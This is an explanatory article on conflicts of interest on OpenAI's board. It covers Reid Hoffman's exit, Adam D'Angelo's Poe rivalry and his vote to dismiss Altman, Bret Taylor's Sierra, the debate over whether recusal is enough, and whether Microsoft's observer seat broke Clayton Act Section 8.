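# Conflicts of interest on OpenAI's board: Reid Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo and Microsoft

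## What counts as a conflict of interest on OpenAI's board?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, answers to the board of a nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. Three outside ties to that board have raised questions about divided loyalty. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left the board in March 2023 while he was backing other AI companies. Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board while running Quora, a question-and-answer website whose service Poe lets people use many companies' chatbots. Until July 2024, Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, had a board observer who could attend meetings and see board papers but could not vote.

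A director has a conflict of interest when another interest or duty could sway a decision they make for the organisation. A conflict need not involve wrongdoing, and a director with a serious one can still vote impeccably for years. A terrible decision doesn't necessarily mean the director had a conflict.

### A business under a nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm because it needed more money to develop very large AI models, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023). The new arm was a limited partnership, with investors and employees as limited partners. The nonprofit was the general partner and kept control through its board. OpenAI said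 when it announced the partnership that all investors and employees signed an agreement putting the company's charter first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. This condition appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

In most companies, the shareholders elect the directors, who look after the shareholders' money. OpenAI deliberately gave its investors no such control over its board, which is common for businesses owned by a charity. The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains that investors in such businesses can receive a share of the profits but typically get no board seat and no vote on who sits on the board, because people would see either as a conflict of interest.

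The restructuring of 28 October 2025 kept the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control and turned the business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission and to weigh the interests of people other than its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that at closing the Foundation held 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held 47 percent. All of them hold ordinary stock. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

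The Foundation controls OpenAI Group by appointing all of its directors, whom it can replace at any time. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, notes that the Foundation's right to appoint these directors is exclusive but its right to remove them is not, which matters in a dispute. The coalition also notes that the Foundation must approve safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, which creates separate difficulties.

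The few people on OpenAI's board, most of them part-time, can dismiss the chief executive of one of the world's most valuable private companies or stop it from releasing a product. This power makes their outside interests matter more.

### Competitors, business partners and personal stakes

Hoffman is the clearest example of a director tied to a competitor, because he co-founded Inflection AI, maker of the chatbot Pi, while he sat on OpenAI's board. Such a director reads OpenAI's plans before the public does and votes on products that could hurt the other company. Even if he keeps the plans secret, he cannot forget them when he advises the competitor.

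Ties to a customer or supplier create a different kind of conflict. Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board and is chief executive of Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 critical review of the restructuring's first year, identifies Sierra as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". The two companies' interests often align, since better models from OpenAI help a firm that builds on them. Their interests conflict over what a partner pays, how early it sees new models, and whether OpenAI starts selling a similar product.

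A leader may also own part of a company that OpenAI pays. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a member of its board, holds shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring, according to the same review. A personal stake like this creates a risk of self-dealing, where an organisation does business with a party that one of its decision-makers has a financial interest in. OpenAI could pay too much or pass over a better supplier, and the decision-maker's shares would gain value.

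These labels fit ties better than people, because one person can have several kinds of tie. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe can be both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI, and *OpenAI Report Card* also lists him as a holder of Cerebras equity. Having money in a company is also different from owing it a duty. Altman's shares in Cerebras give him a reason to favour the company but don't oblige him to. Taylor, as chief executive of Sierra, must put Sierra first when he acts for it, and as chair of OpenAI's board he must put OpenAI first. If the two companies negotiate, he cannot fully serve both, however little money he has at risk.

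### The duty of loyalty and the usual remedies

The law deals with these conflicts mainly through the duty of loyalty, which requires directors to put the organisation's interest before their own or another organisation's. For a charity, that interest is its charitable purpose. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA who has studied OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that when the nonprofit and for-profit sides of a joint venture conflict, the charitable purpose must always take priority. She said the board has the first responsibility for enforcing this, followed by regulators and the courts.

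The duty allows directors to have other interests. A board that excluded everyone with a stake or a job in technology would lose most of the people who understand the business. In practice, organisations manage conflicts with four remedies, each more burdensome for the director than the last.

Disclosure is the mildest remedy for a conflict of interest. The director tells the rest of the board about the interest, and the others can discount the director's advice. The conflicted director still takes part in the discussion and votes.

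Recusal means staying out of the discussion and the vote on the matter concerned. It can also apply to a director's other job. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 while working as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The Foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, a broad exclusion because evaluating advanced models had been part of his work there. Recusal causes little disruption when a conflict touches one contract a year. A director whose other company competes with OpenAI across its whole product line would miss much of the board's business, and would still receive the board papers unless someone withheld them.

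Selling the interest removes the financial motive. This works for shares, though shares in a private company can be hard to sell. It does not remove a director's duty to another employer.

A director can end a conflict by resigning from one position or the other, but resigning from the board means the board loses a member. Hoffman said publicly that he was leaving to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Each departure also gives the remaining directors more influence, so its effect can be larger than it seems at the time.

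### OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI published its clearest rule on financial stakes in 2019, when it announced the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and those who did had to recuse themselves from votes where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

Fortune (2023) later reported a stricter rule, under which no board member could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI may have tightened the rule after 2019, or the magazine may have simplified it. OpenAI's own wording is better evidence of what it promised in 2019.

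Both versions of the rule were meant to stop directors from favouring investors over the mission. They cover stakes in OpenAI but not a director's interest in a rival, a customer or a supplier, and this gap matters in all three cases. Hoffman could have complied with the rule while building Inflection. The rule also refers to a partnership, whereas the business is now a corporation with ordinary shares, and OpenAI's description of the new structure omits the rule. That description calls every director except Altman independent. Since Taylor and D'Angelo are among them, "independent" is best read as independent of OpenAI's management, not as having no business with the company.

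Outside interests fall under a separate conflict of interest policy. US charities must report on such policies in a yearly tax return, Form 990. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 states that the nonprofit had a written policy, required directors, officers and key employees to disclose potential conflicts every year, and regularly monitored and enforced compliance. An earlier return, filed on the 2021 form, gives an idea of how the nonprofit monitored compliance at that time. Its secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy once a year and answered their questions.

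OpenAI also reported on its 2024 return that it had no reportable business transactions that year with its directors and officers, or with companies in which they held 35 percent control. This deserves little weight because the answer covers the nonprofit, which spent $7.8 million in 2024, almost all of it on grants, while OpenAI's business signs the large contracts with suppliers and customers. A director can also own a very valuable stake in a company without coming near 35 percent.

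OpenAI does not appear to have published the policy itself. In the earlier return it described such documents as "available upon request". In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026), which was investigating Altman's investments, asked OpenAI for all its conflict policies since 2015. It also asked for a briefing on the audit committee that the board set up, after Altman was reinstated in 2023, to review conflicts involving directors and officers. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, the House committee noted that OpenAI had disclosed none of the details. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a particular director followed OpenAI's rules about outside interests.

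### Who has sat on the board

Almost all of the board's members have changed since early 2023. Only Altman and D'Angelo were directors both then and in December 2026, and Altman was off the board for part of that time.

- **March to November 2023.** Hoffman left in March, and over the following months the board shrank from nine directors to six, as Semafor reported. *Non-profit motives*, an article from that November, lists the six: Altman, his fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.
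- **17 November 2023.** The board dismissed Altman, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman quit as president the same day. Within four days, as the advocacy group Public Citizen recounts, OpenAI had reversed the decision and Altman was chief executive again.
- **March 2024.** The board had seven members, whom *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) lists: Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.
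- **End of 2024.** Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter had joined, which made nine.
- **Late 2025.** Summers and Simo had left and Adebayo Ogunlesi had joined, which made eight.
- **21 July 2026.** OpenAI announced the appointment of David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards.
- **9 September 2026.** Christiano joined the Foundation's board only. The agreement with California's attorney general that accompanied the restructuring had required a second director who sat on that board alone, and his appointment met the deadline by about six weeks.

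That makes eleven directors as of December 2026. The outside roles below come from the Foundation's announcements, a late-2025 chart by The Information and profiles by Inside Philanthropy.

| Director | Outside role | Seat on OpenAI Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair | Chief executive of Sierra | Director |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's own chief executive | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
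| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Head of a national security institute at Vanderbilt University; former director of the National Security Agency | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners; senior managing director at BlackRock | Director |
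| David Vélez | Founder, chairman and chief executive of Nubank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chairman and chief executive of BNY | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer, no vote |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Observer, no vote |

Vélez runs Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers, mostly in Latin America. Vince runs BNY, a large American custody bank, which holds and administers securities for other institutions. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing that could come as early as 2027.

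Nubank and BNY could each plausibly be an OpenAI customer. The OpenAI Foundation credited Vince with accelerating BNY's investment in AI, and *Nubank Founder David Vélez Joins OpenAI Board Ahead of IPO* (Williams, 2026) linked Vélez's appointment to Nubank's AI push. But when the Foundation announced the two directors, it did not say whether either bank buys anything from OpenAI, or what either man would do if a contract with his bank came before the board.

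## Why did Reid Hoffman leave while Adam D'Angelo stayed?

Some of OpenAI's directors had companies that bought its technology. Reid Hoffman cited such ties when he resigned from the board, but Adam D'Angelo stayed even though he had one too. Bret Taylor became chair in November 2023 and launched an AI company three months later.

### Hoffman's public reasons and Semafor's account

Hoffman announced his departure on LinkedIn on 3 March 2023, and his main reason was investment in OpenAI's customers. He wrote that he and Greylock, the venture capital firm where he was a partner, would invest in companies "like Tome and Coda" that use OpenAI's models, according to Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board*. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, reported that Hoffman had joined Tome's board during the presentation software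 company's first funding round in 2021.

Companies like Tome pay OpenAI for each use of a model. In the week Hoffman resigned, OpenAI set a price of about a fifth of a cent per 750 words, according to NECN. Tome's competitors could suspect Hoffman of getting Tome a lower price or early access to a new model. Hoffman asked in his post whether his seat on a charity's board might appear to bring "differential economic advancement". He added that OpenAI had always been careful to avoid conflicts and presented his exit as a precaution.

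He also mentioned Inflection AI, which he had co-founded in 2022. This was the more serious tie, because Inflection was developing large language models to compete with OpenAI's. Elon Musk's departure from the board in 2018 was a precedent, as OpenAI said he was leaving to avoid a conflict with Tesla's work on AI.

In November 2023, two days after the board dismissed Altman, Semafor reported that Altman had insisted that Hoffman leave and that Hoffman was privately unhappy, citing people familiar with the situation. One of them said Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people he had helped create it largely for the sake of his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment and Altman did not respond.

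Both accounts could be true, since Altman could have pushed Hoffman out over a real conflict and let him call it voluntary. Hoffman's post is good evidence of what the conflict was but poor evidence of who made the decision, because people who are asked to resign often don't admit it. The claim that Altman insisted rests on unnamed people who spoke during a fight over who would run OpenAI, when both sides had reasons to talk to reporters. It is plausible, but it leaves his reason unclear. He may have worried about a competitor's founder reading OpenAI's plans, or he may have wanted Hoffman gone for some other reason. In public they were friendly. The Malay Mail reported that Hoffman called himself OpenAI's "ally" and that Altman replied that he looked forward to "much more collaboration".

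### Where Poe and GPTs overlapped

When Hoffman left, D'Angelo's chatbot service, Poe, had been open to the public for about a month. D'Angelo had joined OpenAI's board in 2018. He told Semafor in April 2023 that the seat appealed to him partly because it would let him "keep tabs on the world of AI". By early 2022, he said, Quora had concluded that AI was good enough to matter to its business. Quora started building Poe that August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November while Poe was still in development. Gruber (2022) reproduced D'Angelo's announcement of an invitation-only test on 21 December.

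Poe began mainly as a reseller. Subscribers paid Quora for access to several companies' models, and Quora paid the companies. This made Quora a customer of OpenAI, though anyone who only wanted OpenAI's models could already get them from ChatGPT. D'Angelo's pitch to AI developers was that they were good at research but often lacked the "consumer DNA" to build a popular product. He made an exception for OpenAI, which he expected to develop that consumer DNA eventually.

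In April 2023 Poe began letting outsiders build chatbots on its platform. On 25 October, according to PYMNTS, D'Angelo announced that Poe would pay them. Twelve days later, on 6 November, OpenAI announced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users could build and share. The table compares the two offers, using D'Angelo's description in VentureBeat's *Poe wants to be the app store of conversational AI* and OpenAI's own in *Introducing GPTs* (2023).

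| | Poe in late October 2023 | GPTs as announced on 6 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building a chatbot | Directly on Poe, or by connecting a developer's own software | In conversation with ChatGPT, without coding; developers could connect outside services |
| Models available | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and any model a developer added | OpenAI only |
| Finding chatbots | Within Poe | A store with leaderboards, planned for later that month |
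| Paying the makers | A share of the revenue from subscribers they brought in; fees per message to follow | Earnings based on how many people used the chatbot, "in the coming months" |

The two companies therefore overlapped in building, distributing and earning money from custom chatbots. Someone with an idea for a language tutor could now take it to either one. Poe kept one clear advantage, its choice of models. But OpenAI was now both Quora's supplier and its competitor for chatbot makers.

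On the day the board dismissed Altman, though, much of the competition was still to come. Poe had been paying bot makers for about three weeks, and GPT makers could not yet earn anything. OpenAI missed its November target for the GPT store and opened it about two months after announcing GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*.

### Did the rivalry drive D'Angelo's vote?

The board dismissed Altman eleven days after the GPTs announcement. Many people concluded that D'Angelo had voted to protect Poe. Marcus recalled in *Not consistently candid* that this was a "wildly popular opinion on X".

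D'Angelo did have a lot at stake. He had said in 2023 that most of Quora's energy was going into Poe, according to Forbes' *Inside Quora’s Quest for Relevance* (2024). Quora's older website was meanwhile struggling to stay relevant. His vote was also essential, because a majority of the six-member board required all four directors who turned against Altman.

The board's earlier discussions make the timing look less suspicious. Helen Toner, another of the four, said on a podcast in May 2024 that after she co-wrote a paper published in October 2023, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said the directors were by then "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. This suggests that the talks began before OpenAI announced GPTs, although Toner gave no exact date. D'Angelo could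 also have learned of GPTs before the public did, which would make the announcement date a poor guide to his motives.

Toner's explanation was that all four directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. Her examples go back well before GPTs. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter in November 2022. *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, a partial transcript of the podcast, includes her complaint that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. *The Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey also described a board that had come to distrust Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises her account, in which the trouble began as early as winter 2022.

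Toner has an interest in defending a decision she helped make, and she can't know D'Angelo's private reasons. But her account has been consistent. When she resigned in November 2023, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to "effectively supervise the company".

Sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also makes it more likely that the directors' distrust of Altman was sincere. Parts of 2025 depositions, including those of Toner and fellow former director Tasha McCauley, became public before the 2026 trial, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). At the trial, directors and executives testified about their concerns with Altman, and Musk's lawyer cited testimony that Altman was dishonest. Altman answered, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The testimony doesn't rule out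 that D'Angelo had a further reason of his own.

Altman's defence of D'Angelo is more surprising, because D'Angelo had just voted to dismiss him. After his return, Altman (2023) wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear about the potential conflict, had recused himself "when appropriate", and had offered to leave the board if the others thought it necessary. Altman also called Quora "a large customer" and said the board had found it useful to have a customer's view.

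Altman's statement is good evidence that D'Angelo disclosed the conflict, since Altman had little personal reason to invent this. But Altman was also making peace with D'Angelo, who would remain one of the three directors overseeing him. He didn't say which decisions D'Angelo had recused himself from, or mention GPTs. D'Angelo did not recuse himself from the vote to dismiss Altman, and if that vote had been about Poe, recusing himself from smaller matters would have done little good.

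The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal. OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Larry Summers would oversee the review, so D'Angelo was not supervising an inquiry into his own conduct. The firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reported that Taylor told reporters the review also found that the earlier board acted in good faith.

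A finding of good faith counts against the theory about Poe, because a director who votes to protect his own company is not acting in good faith. But the finding covers the board as a group, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers examined Quora's position or asked D'Angelo about GPTs. When the review ended, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its conflict of interest policy.

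D'Angelo has denied that the companies compete at all. According to Best of AI's summary, *Quora CEO Adam D’Angelo talks about AI, chatbot platform Poe* (2024), he told TechCrunch in May 2024 that he expected more collaboration and that OpenAI was Poe's biggest source of models. A month later, in Lightspeed's *Highlights from #GenSF featuring Adam D’Angelo* (2024), he described Poe's competitors as other "AI aggregator" services. That description is fair for the business as a whole, but it leaves out custom chatbots, where the two companies were plainly competing for the same makers and users.

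His point about supply is better. Dismissing Altman was unlikely to protect Poe, because GPTs were already out and a new chief executive would have had good reason to keep them. A crisis at OpenAI also threatened Poe's access to the models it depended on most. This isn't conclusive, since people do act against their commercial interest when they are angry. But for the theory to be true, D'Angelo must have been calculating enough to misuse his seat and also careless about the result.

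Poe was probably not the main reason for D'Angelo's vote. Nobody can rule out that it made him lose patience with Altman a little sooner, and D'Angelo himself might not know whether it did. Even if the conflict didn't affect his vote, it did harm by giving people an easy reason to dismiss the board's complaint about Altman's honesty when the directors most needed others to believe it.

### Bret Taylor and the search for one standard

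Taylor is still the chair three years after taking the role in November 2023, although he wrote at the time that he already had "a full plate of commitments" and would step away once the board had completed its transitional tasks (Taylor, 2023).

One of those commitments was Sierra, which he was already preparing to launch. He and Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, launched the company in February 2024 with $110 million in funding. In *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*, Robison (2024) asked Taylor whether he could hold both positions. Taylor answered that his work at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations, and that Sierra was an OpenAI customer, did not compete directly with OpenAI, and was not trying to build artificial general intelligence. He said he would recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap".

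OpenAI's products already overlapped somewhat with Sierra's. When OpenAI announced GPTs three months earlier, it said companies were using internal versions to help support staff answer customers' questions. Sierra's chatbots talk to customers directly, so the products were different, but a company with a limited customer service budget might well compare them.

A rule that customers may stay and competitors must leave would explain only part of what happened. It fits Musk and Hoffman, who both had ties to companies developing their own AI, and it roughly fits Taylor. But Hoffman's post was mostly about investments in OpenAI's customers, which this rule would have allowed him to keep. The rule also fits D'Angelo less well after November 2023, when Quora was both a customer and a competitor. His stake in the competition grew in January 2024, when Quora announced that it had raised $75 million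 to develop Poe.

D'Angelo and Taylor run their companies, whereas Hoffman was a founder and investor who did not manage Inflection day to day. If directors were judged by how much time they spent working for the other company, Hoffman would have had the best claim to stay.

A better explanation is what each company builds. Inflection was developing large language models, the technology at the centre of OpenAI's work, so almost any board paper about research, spending or safety could have helped it. D'Angelo told Semafor that Quora was happy not to need its own models, and Taylor made a similar distinction for Sierra. A director whose company only sells products built on other companies' models has less use for OpenAI's research plans. Hoffman also expected to back many businesses that used OpenAI's models, so keeping track of his recusals would have become steadily harder.

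Even this standard works only roughly, because by 2023 OpenAI was also a consumer software company whose plans for ChatGPT were valuable to Poe. OpenAI also didn't claim to be applying a fixed rule. In his statement about D'Angelo, Altman wrote that the company would rely on full disclosure and leave the board to decide how to manage each conflict. That approach allows similar cases to end differently, partly because of circumstances that have little to do with the conflict itself. Altman reportedly wanted Hoffman to leave. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on after Altman's return, and removing him too would have left none of them on the board.

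### Is recusal enough?

Taylor's promise works only if a director can separate decisions affected by a conflict of interest from the rest of the board's work. In December 2023, Meyer asked corporate governance experts whether directors can do this. The experts were discussing directors of Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet who had backed AI startups, including Hoffman, a Microsoft director, but their arguments apply to OpenAI too.

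Nell Minow, vice chair of the advisory firm ValueEdge Advisors, thought each of these directors should choose one company and give the other seat to someone independent. She doubted that staying out of particular votes would help, because "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy." Charles Elson, who founded a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, agreed that directors cannot compete with a company while sitting on its board. But he thought the case for leaving was stronger when the potential competition was greater.

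David Berger, a lawyer at the Silicon Valley firm Wilson Sonsini, described a different tradition in California, which protects the movement of knowledge between companies. For example, the state restricts agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Companies often invite people onto their boards because of their knowledge of the industry. In Berger's view, a company must decide whether that knowledge is worth the risk and whether it trusts the person not to misuse what they learn. He also acknowledged that such close connections have drawbacks, including the danger of monopolies.

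Reed Albergotti made a similar case for Hoffman in Semafor, arguing that for a startup, a board with an apparent conflict can be better than an inexperienced one. Hoffman had long experience as a founder and investor, and knew how to handle disputes among managers. He was also so wealthy that Inflection's failure would hardly have affected him, which gave him little reason to leak OpenAI's secrets.

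Albergotti added that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop Altman's dismissal. That is a reason to have kept Hoffman on the board only if the dismissal was a mistake, and directors who thought Altman had misled them would count it against keeping Hoffman.

The argument from wealth also has limits. It applies poorly to D'Angelo, whose company had bet its future on Poe, or to Taylor, who was building Sierra from the start. It also leaves out a director's duties to another company. Elson pointed to John Doerr, an Alphabet director who had stopped making new investments at his venture capital firm years earlier but remained its chair. Elson said Doerr still owed the firm a duty, however small his daily role. For the same reason, Hoffman's distance from Inflection's management is a weak defence.

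Much of this disagreement is about what directors learn when they are not voting. Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School told Meyer that boards usually let a conflicted director stay on the board but leave the room when the conflict arises. Critics object that the director still knows too much about both companies. Recusal can stop Taylor from voting on Sierra's contract with OpenAI, but he may not recognise that a product plan affects Sierra until he has read it.

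Minow's case is therefore very strong for someone in Hoffman's position at Inflection, where nearly every important subject overlapped. For Taylor and D'Angelo, recusal could work if somebody else decided when it applied and kept the relevant papers from them. Taylor's wording in 2024 left unclear who would judge the "potential for overlap". The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders to vote out a director over a conflict, though Chia noted that shareholders very rarely do so even at listed companies.

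## What did Microsoft's ties to the board allow, and were they lawful?

Microsoft mattered far more to OpenAI than Quora or Sierra did. By 2023 it had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. It supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train its models and sold products built on them. It was also tied to the board, first through Reid Hoffman and later through an observer.

### A shared director and an observer

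Hoffman joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and sat on OpenAI's from March 2018 to March 2023, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers had first said that Hoffman joined OpenAI's board a year earlier. He was a voting director of both organisations for five years, so he owed a duty to both when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, with $1 billion in 2019. His stated reasons for leaving OpenAI's board concerned his AI investments, and he kept his Microsoft seat.

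OpenAI announced Microsoft's observer seat on 29 November 2023, when Altman returned as chief executive. Microsoft gave the seat to Deannah Templeton, its vice president for partnerships and operations in technology and research. In their *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), Musk and his AI company xAI date her service from about the day of the announcement. Some accounts give December, perhaps because she took up the seat then.

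Microsoft wanted the observer seat because Altman's dismissal had surprised it. It learned of the decision only shortly before the public did, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in interviews that week that OpenAI's governance had to change. An observer could warn Microsoft of a developing dispute but could not stop the board from acting.

Board observers can influence a company even though they cannot vote. In a 2020 case about the tobacco company Altria and the e-cigarette maker Juul, two members of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, wrote of observers that "While they don't have a vote, they certainly have a say" (quoted in the law firm Cadwalader's *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws’ Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates*, 2025). Observers often join confidential discussions of strategy, argue for the outcome they prefer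 and receive important data.

The public record does not show how much of this Templeton did. According to the complaint, OpenAI's bylaws neither provided for non-voting members nor prohibited them, so her access depended on what the two companies had agreed. Her loyalties were clearer than Hoffman's, because an observer usually owes the organisation no duty of loyalty and she was there to represent Microsoft. The others in the room knew this and could decide what to say in front of her, which was harder with a director who sat on both companies' boards.

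### Why Microsoft gave up the seat

Microsoft gave up its observer seat in a letter to OpenAI dated 9 July 2024. It wrote that the seat had provided insight into the board's work without compromising the board's independence. Microsoft said it no longer needed an observer because it had seen significant progress by the new board over the previous eight months and was confident in the company's direction.

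Reporters credited antitrust pressure instead, mainly because of the timing. Competition authorities in the EU, the UK and the US were examining the partnership. Less than two weeks before the letter, the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, had announced further questions about the two companies' agreements.

Apple's behaviour supports the reporters' explanation. Apple had agreed in June to build ChatGPT into its devices, and news outlets reported in early July that Phil Schiller, who runs its App Store, would also join the board as an observer. Within about a week, they reported that Apple would not take the seat. Microsoft's confidence in the new board can't explain why Apple, which had never attended a meeting, also changed its mind. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors.

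The evidence that antitrust pressure influenced these decisions is still circumstantial. Apple may have had its own reasons, and OpenAI may have decided that it did not want two competing technology companies sitting in on its board meetings. Microsoft's explanation is plausible, because the seat was worth less once OpenAI had a stable board. But it leaves out the regulators, whom a company in Microsoft's position would surely have considered.

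### Does Section 8 apply?

The main US law on shared directors is Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which Congress passed in 1914. It bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at once. The law aims to remove the opportunity for competitors to coordinate decisions or exchange secrets, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that a shared director harmed competition. Its wording, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, raises different problems for Hoffman and Templeton.

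Section 8 applies only if the same person holds a post at both companies. Hoffman clearly meets this requirement. Templeton may not, even if an observer counts as a director. Section 8 covers an officer only if the board of directors chose that officer, and a vice president of partnerships might not qualify. Musk's lawyers tried to fix this weakness by calling her the agent of Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and calling Scott the agent of Nadella, who is both an officer and a director. A simpler argument is that Microsoft itself served on OpenAI's board through a representative. Lawyers call this deputization, and some courts have accepted it for directors.

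Hoffman also clearly meets Section 8's requirement that the person be a director or officer. Whether Templeton meets it as an observer depends on how literally a judge reads the law. Section 8 does not mention observers, and when Congress widened it in 1990, it added only officers chosen by the board. That suggests Congress would have named observers if it had wanted to cover them. But courts have refused to let a company escape the law by giving its representative on a competitor's board another title. An observer can hear the same secrets as a director, so a rule that ignored observers would be easy to avoid.

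Section 8 of the Clayton Act covers "any two corporations" except banks, banking associations and trust companies, whether or not they are listed on a stock exchange. A 2023 Fortune article wrongly described it as applying only to listed companies. The US government has enforced it against private companies. In December 2024, after scrutiny from the Justice Department, the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from the board of Epic Games, a private company, and gave up its unilateral right to appoint directors or observers there. Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) also treats the law as a concern for public and private companies.

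The law has no exemption for nonprofits either, and OpenAI, Inc. was a nonprofit corporation. It is less clear whether the nonprofit itself competed with Microsoft. Hoffman and Templeton sat with its board, but its subsidiaries sold the products, and the main subsidiaries were a limited partnership and later limited liability companies. Musk's lawyers treated them all as one organisation. A judge could reasonably agree, since the nonprofit existed partly to control those subsidiaries. The October 2025 restructuring makes the question easier to answer for any future tie, because OpenAI Group is a corporation with its own board.

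Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft's Copilot competed with ChatGPT. By November 2023, when Templeton took her seat, both companies were offering AI assistants to the public and businesses. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report in July 2024, a few weeks after she left.

The claim against Hoffman is weaker on this point. OpenAI was a research laboratory when he joined its board, and it released ChatGPT about four months before he left. Section 8 gives a director who was eligible when chosen a year to leave one of the posts if a later change in either company's affairs makes them incompatible. If the two companies began competing when ChatGPT came out, Hoffman left well within the year. Musk's side could answer that they began competing earlier, because OpenAI had sold access to its models since 2020 and Microsoft had offered some of the same models through its cloud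 service since 2021.

**Size.** Section 8 ignores small companies and small overlaps, and the government adjusts its dollar limits every year. At the 2024 level, each corporation needed more than $48,559,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits. Even then, the law allows a shared director if any of these exemptions applies:

- either corporation's competitive sales are below $4,855,900;
- either corporation's competitive sales are below 2 percent of its total sales;
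- each corporation's competitive sales are below 4 percent of its total sales.

Competitive sales are a company's revenue, in its last completed financial year, from products it sells in competition with the other company. For almost all of Templeton's time as observer, Microsoft's last completed year was the one that ended in June 2023. Its revenue that year was about $212 billion, so its competitive sales had to reach about $4.2 billion to pass the 2 percent mark. Using that year's sales could have helped Microsoft a great deal, because it did not start selling its Copilot assistant for Microsoft 365, its office software, until November 2023. Microsoft probably fell below the mark if only AI assistants and access to models counted, but probably passed it if Bing's search advertising counted too.

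Musk's lawyers alleged that the companies exceeded the limits but gave no sales figures. Neither tie was a clear violation. Hoffman was a director, but the two organisations may not have been competitors for much of his time on both boards. Templeton served when they were competing, but she may not have been a director, and Microsoft's competing sales may have been below the limits.

### The claim in Musk's lawsuit

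Musk filed his federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024, less than a month after Templeton left. The original complaint did not mention Section 8. On 14 November he added a Section 8 claim, along with xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft, Hoffman and Templeton as defendants. The plaintiffs then asked the court for an injunction barring the companies from sharing directors and from benefiting from information they had already exchanged through shared directors.

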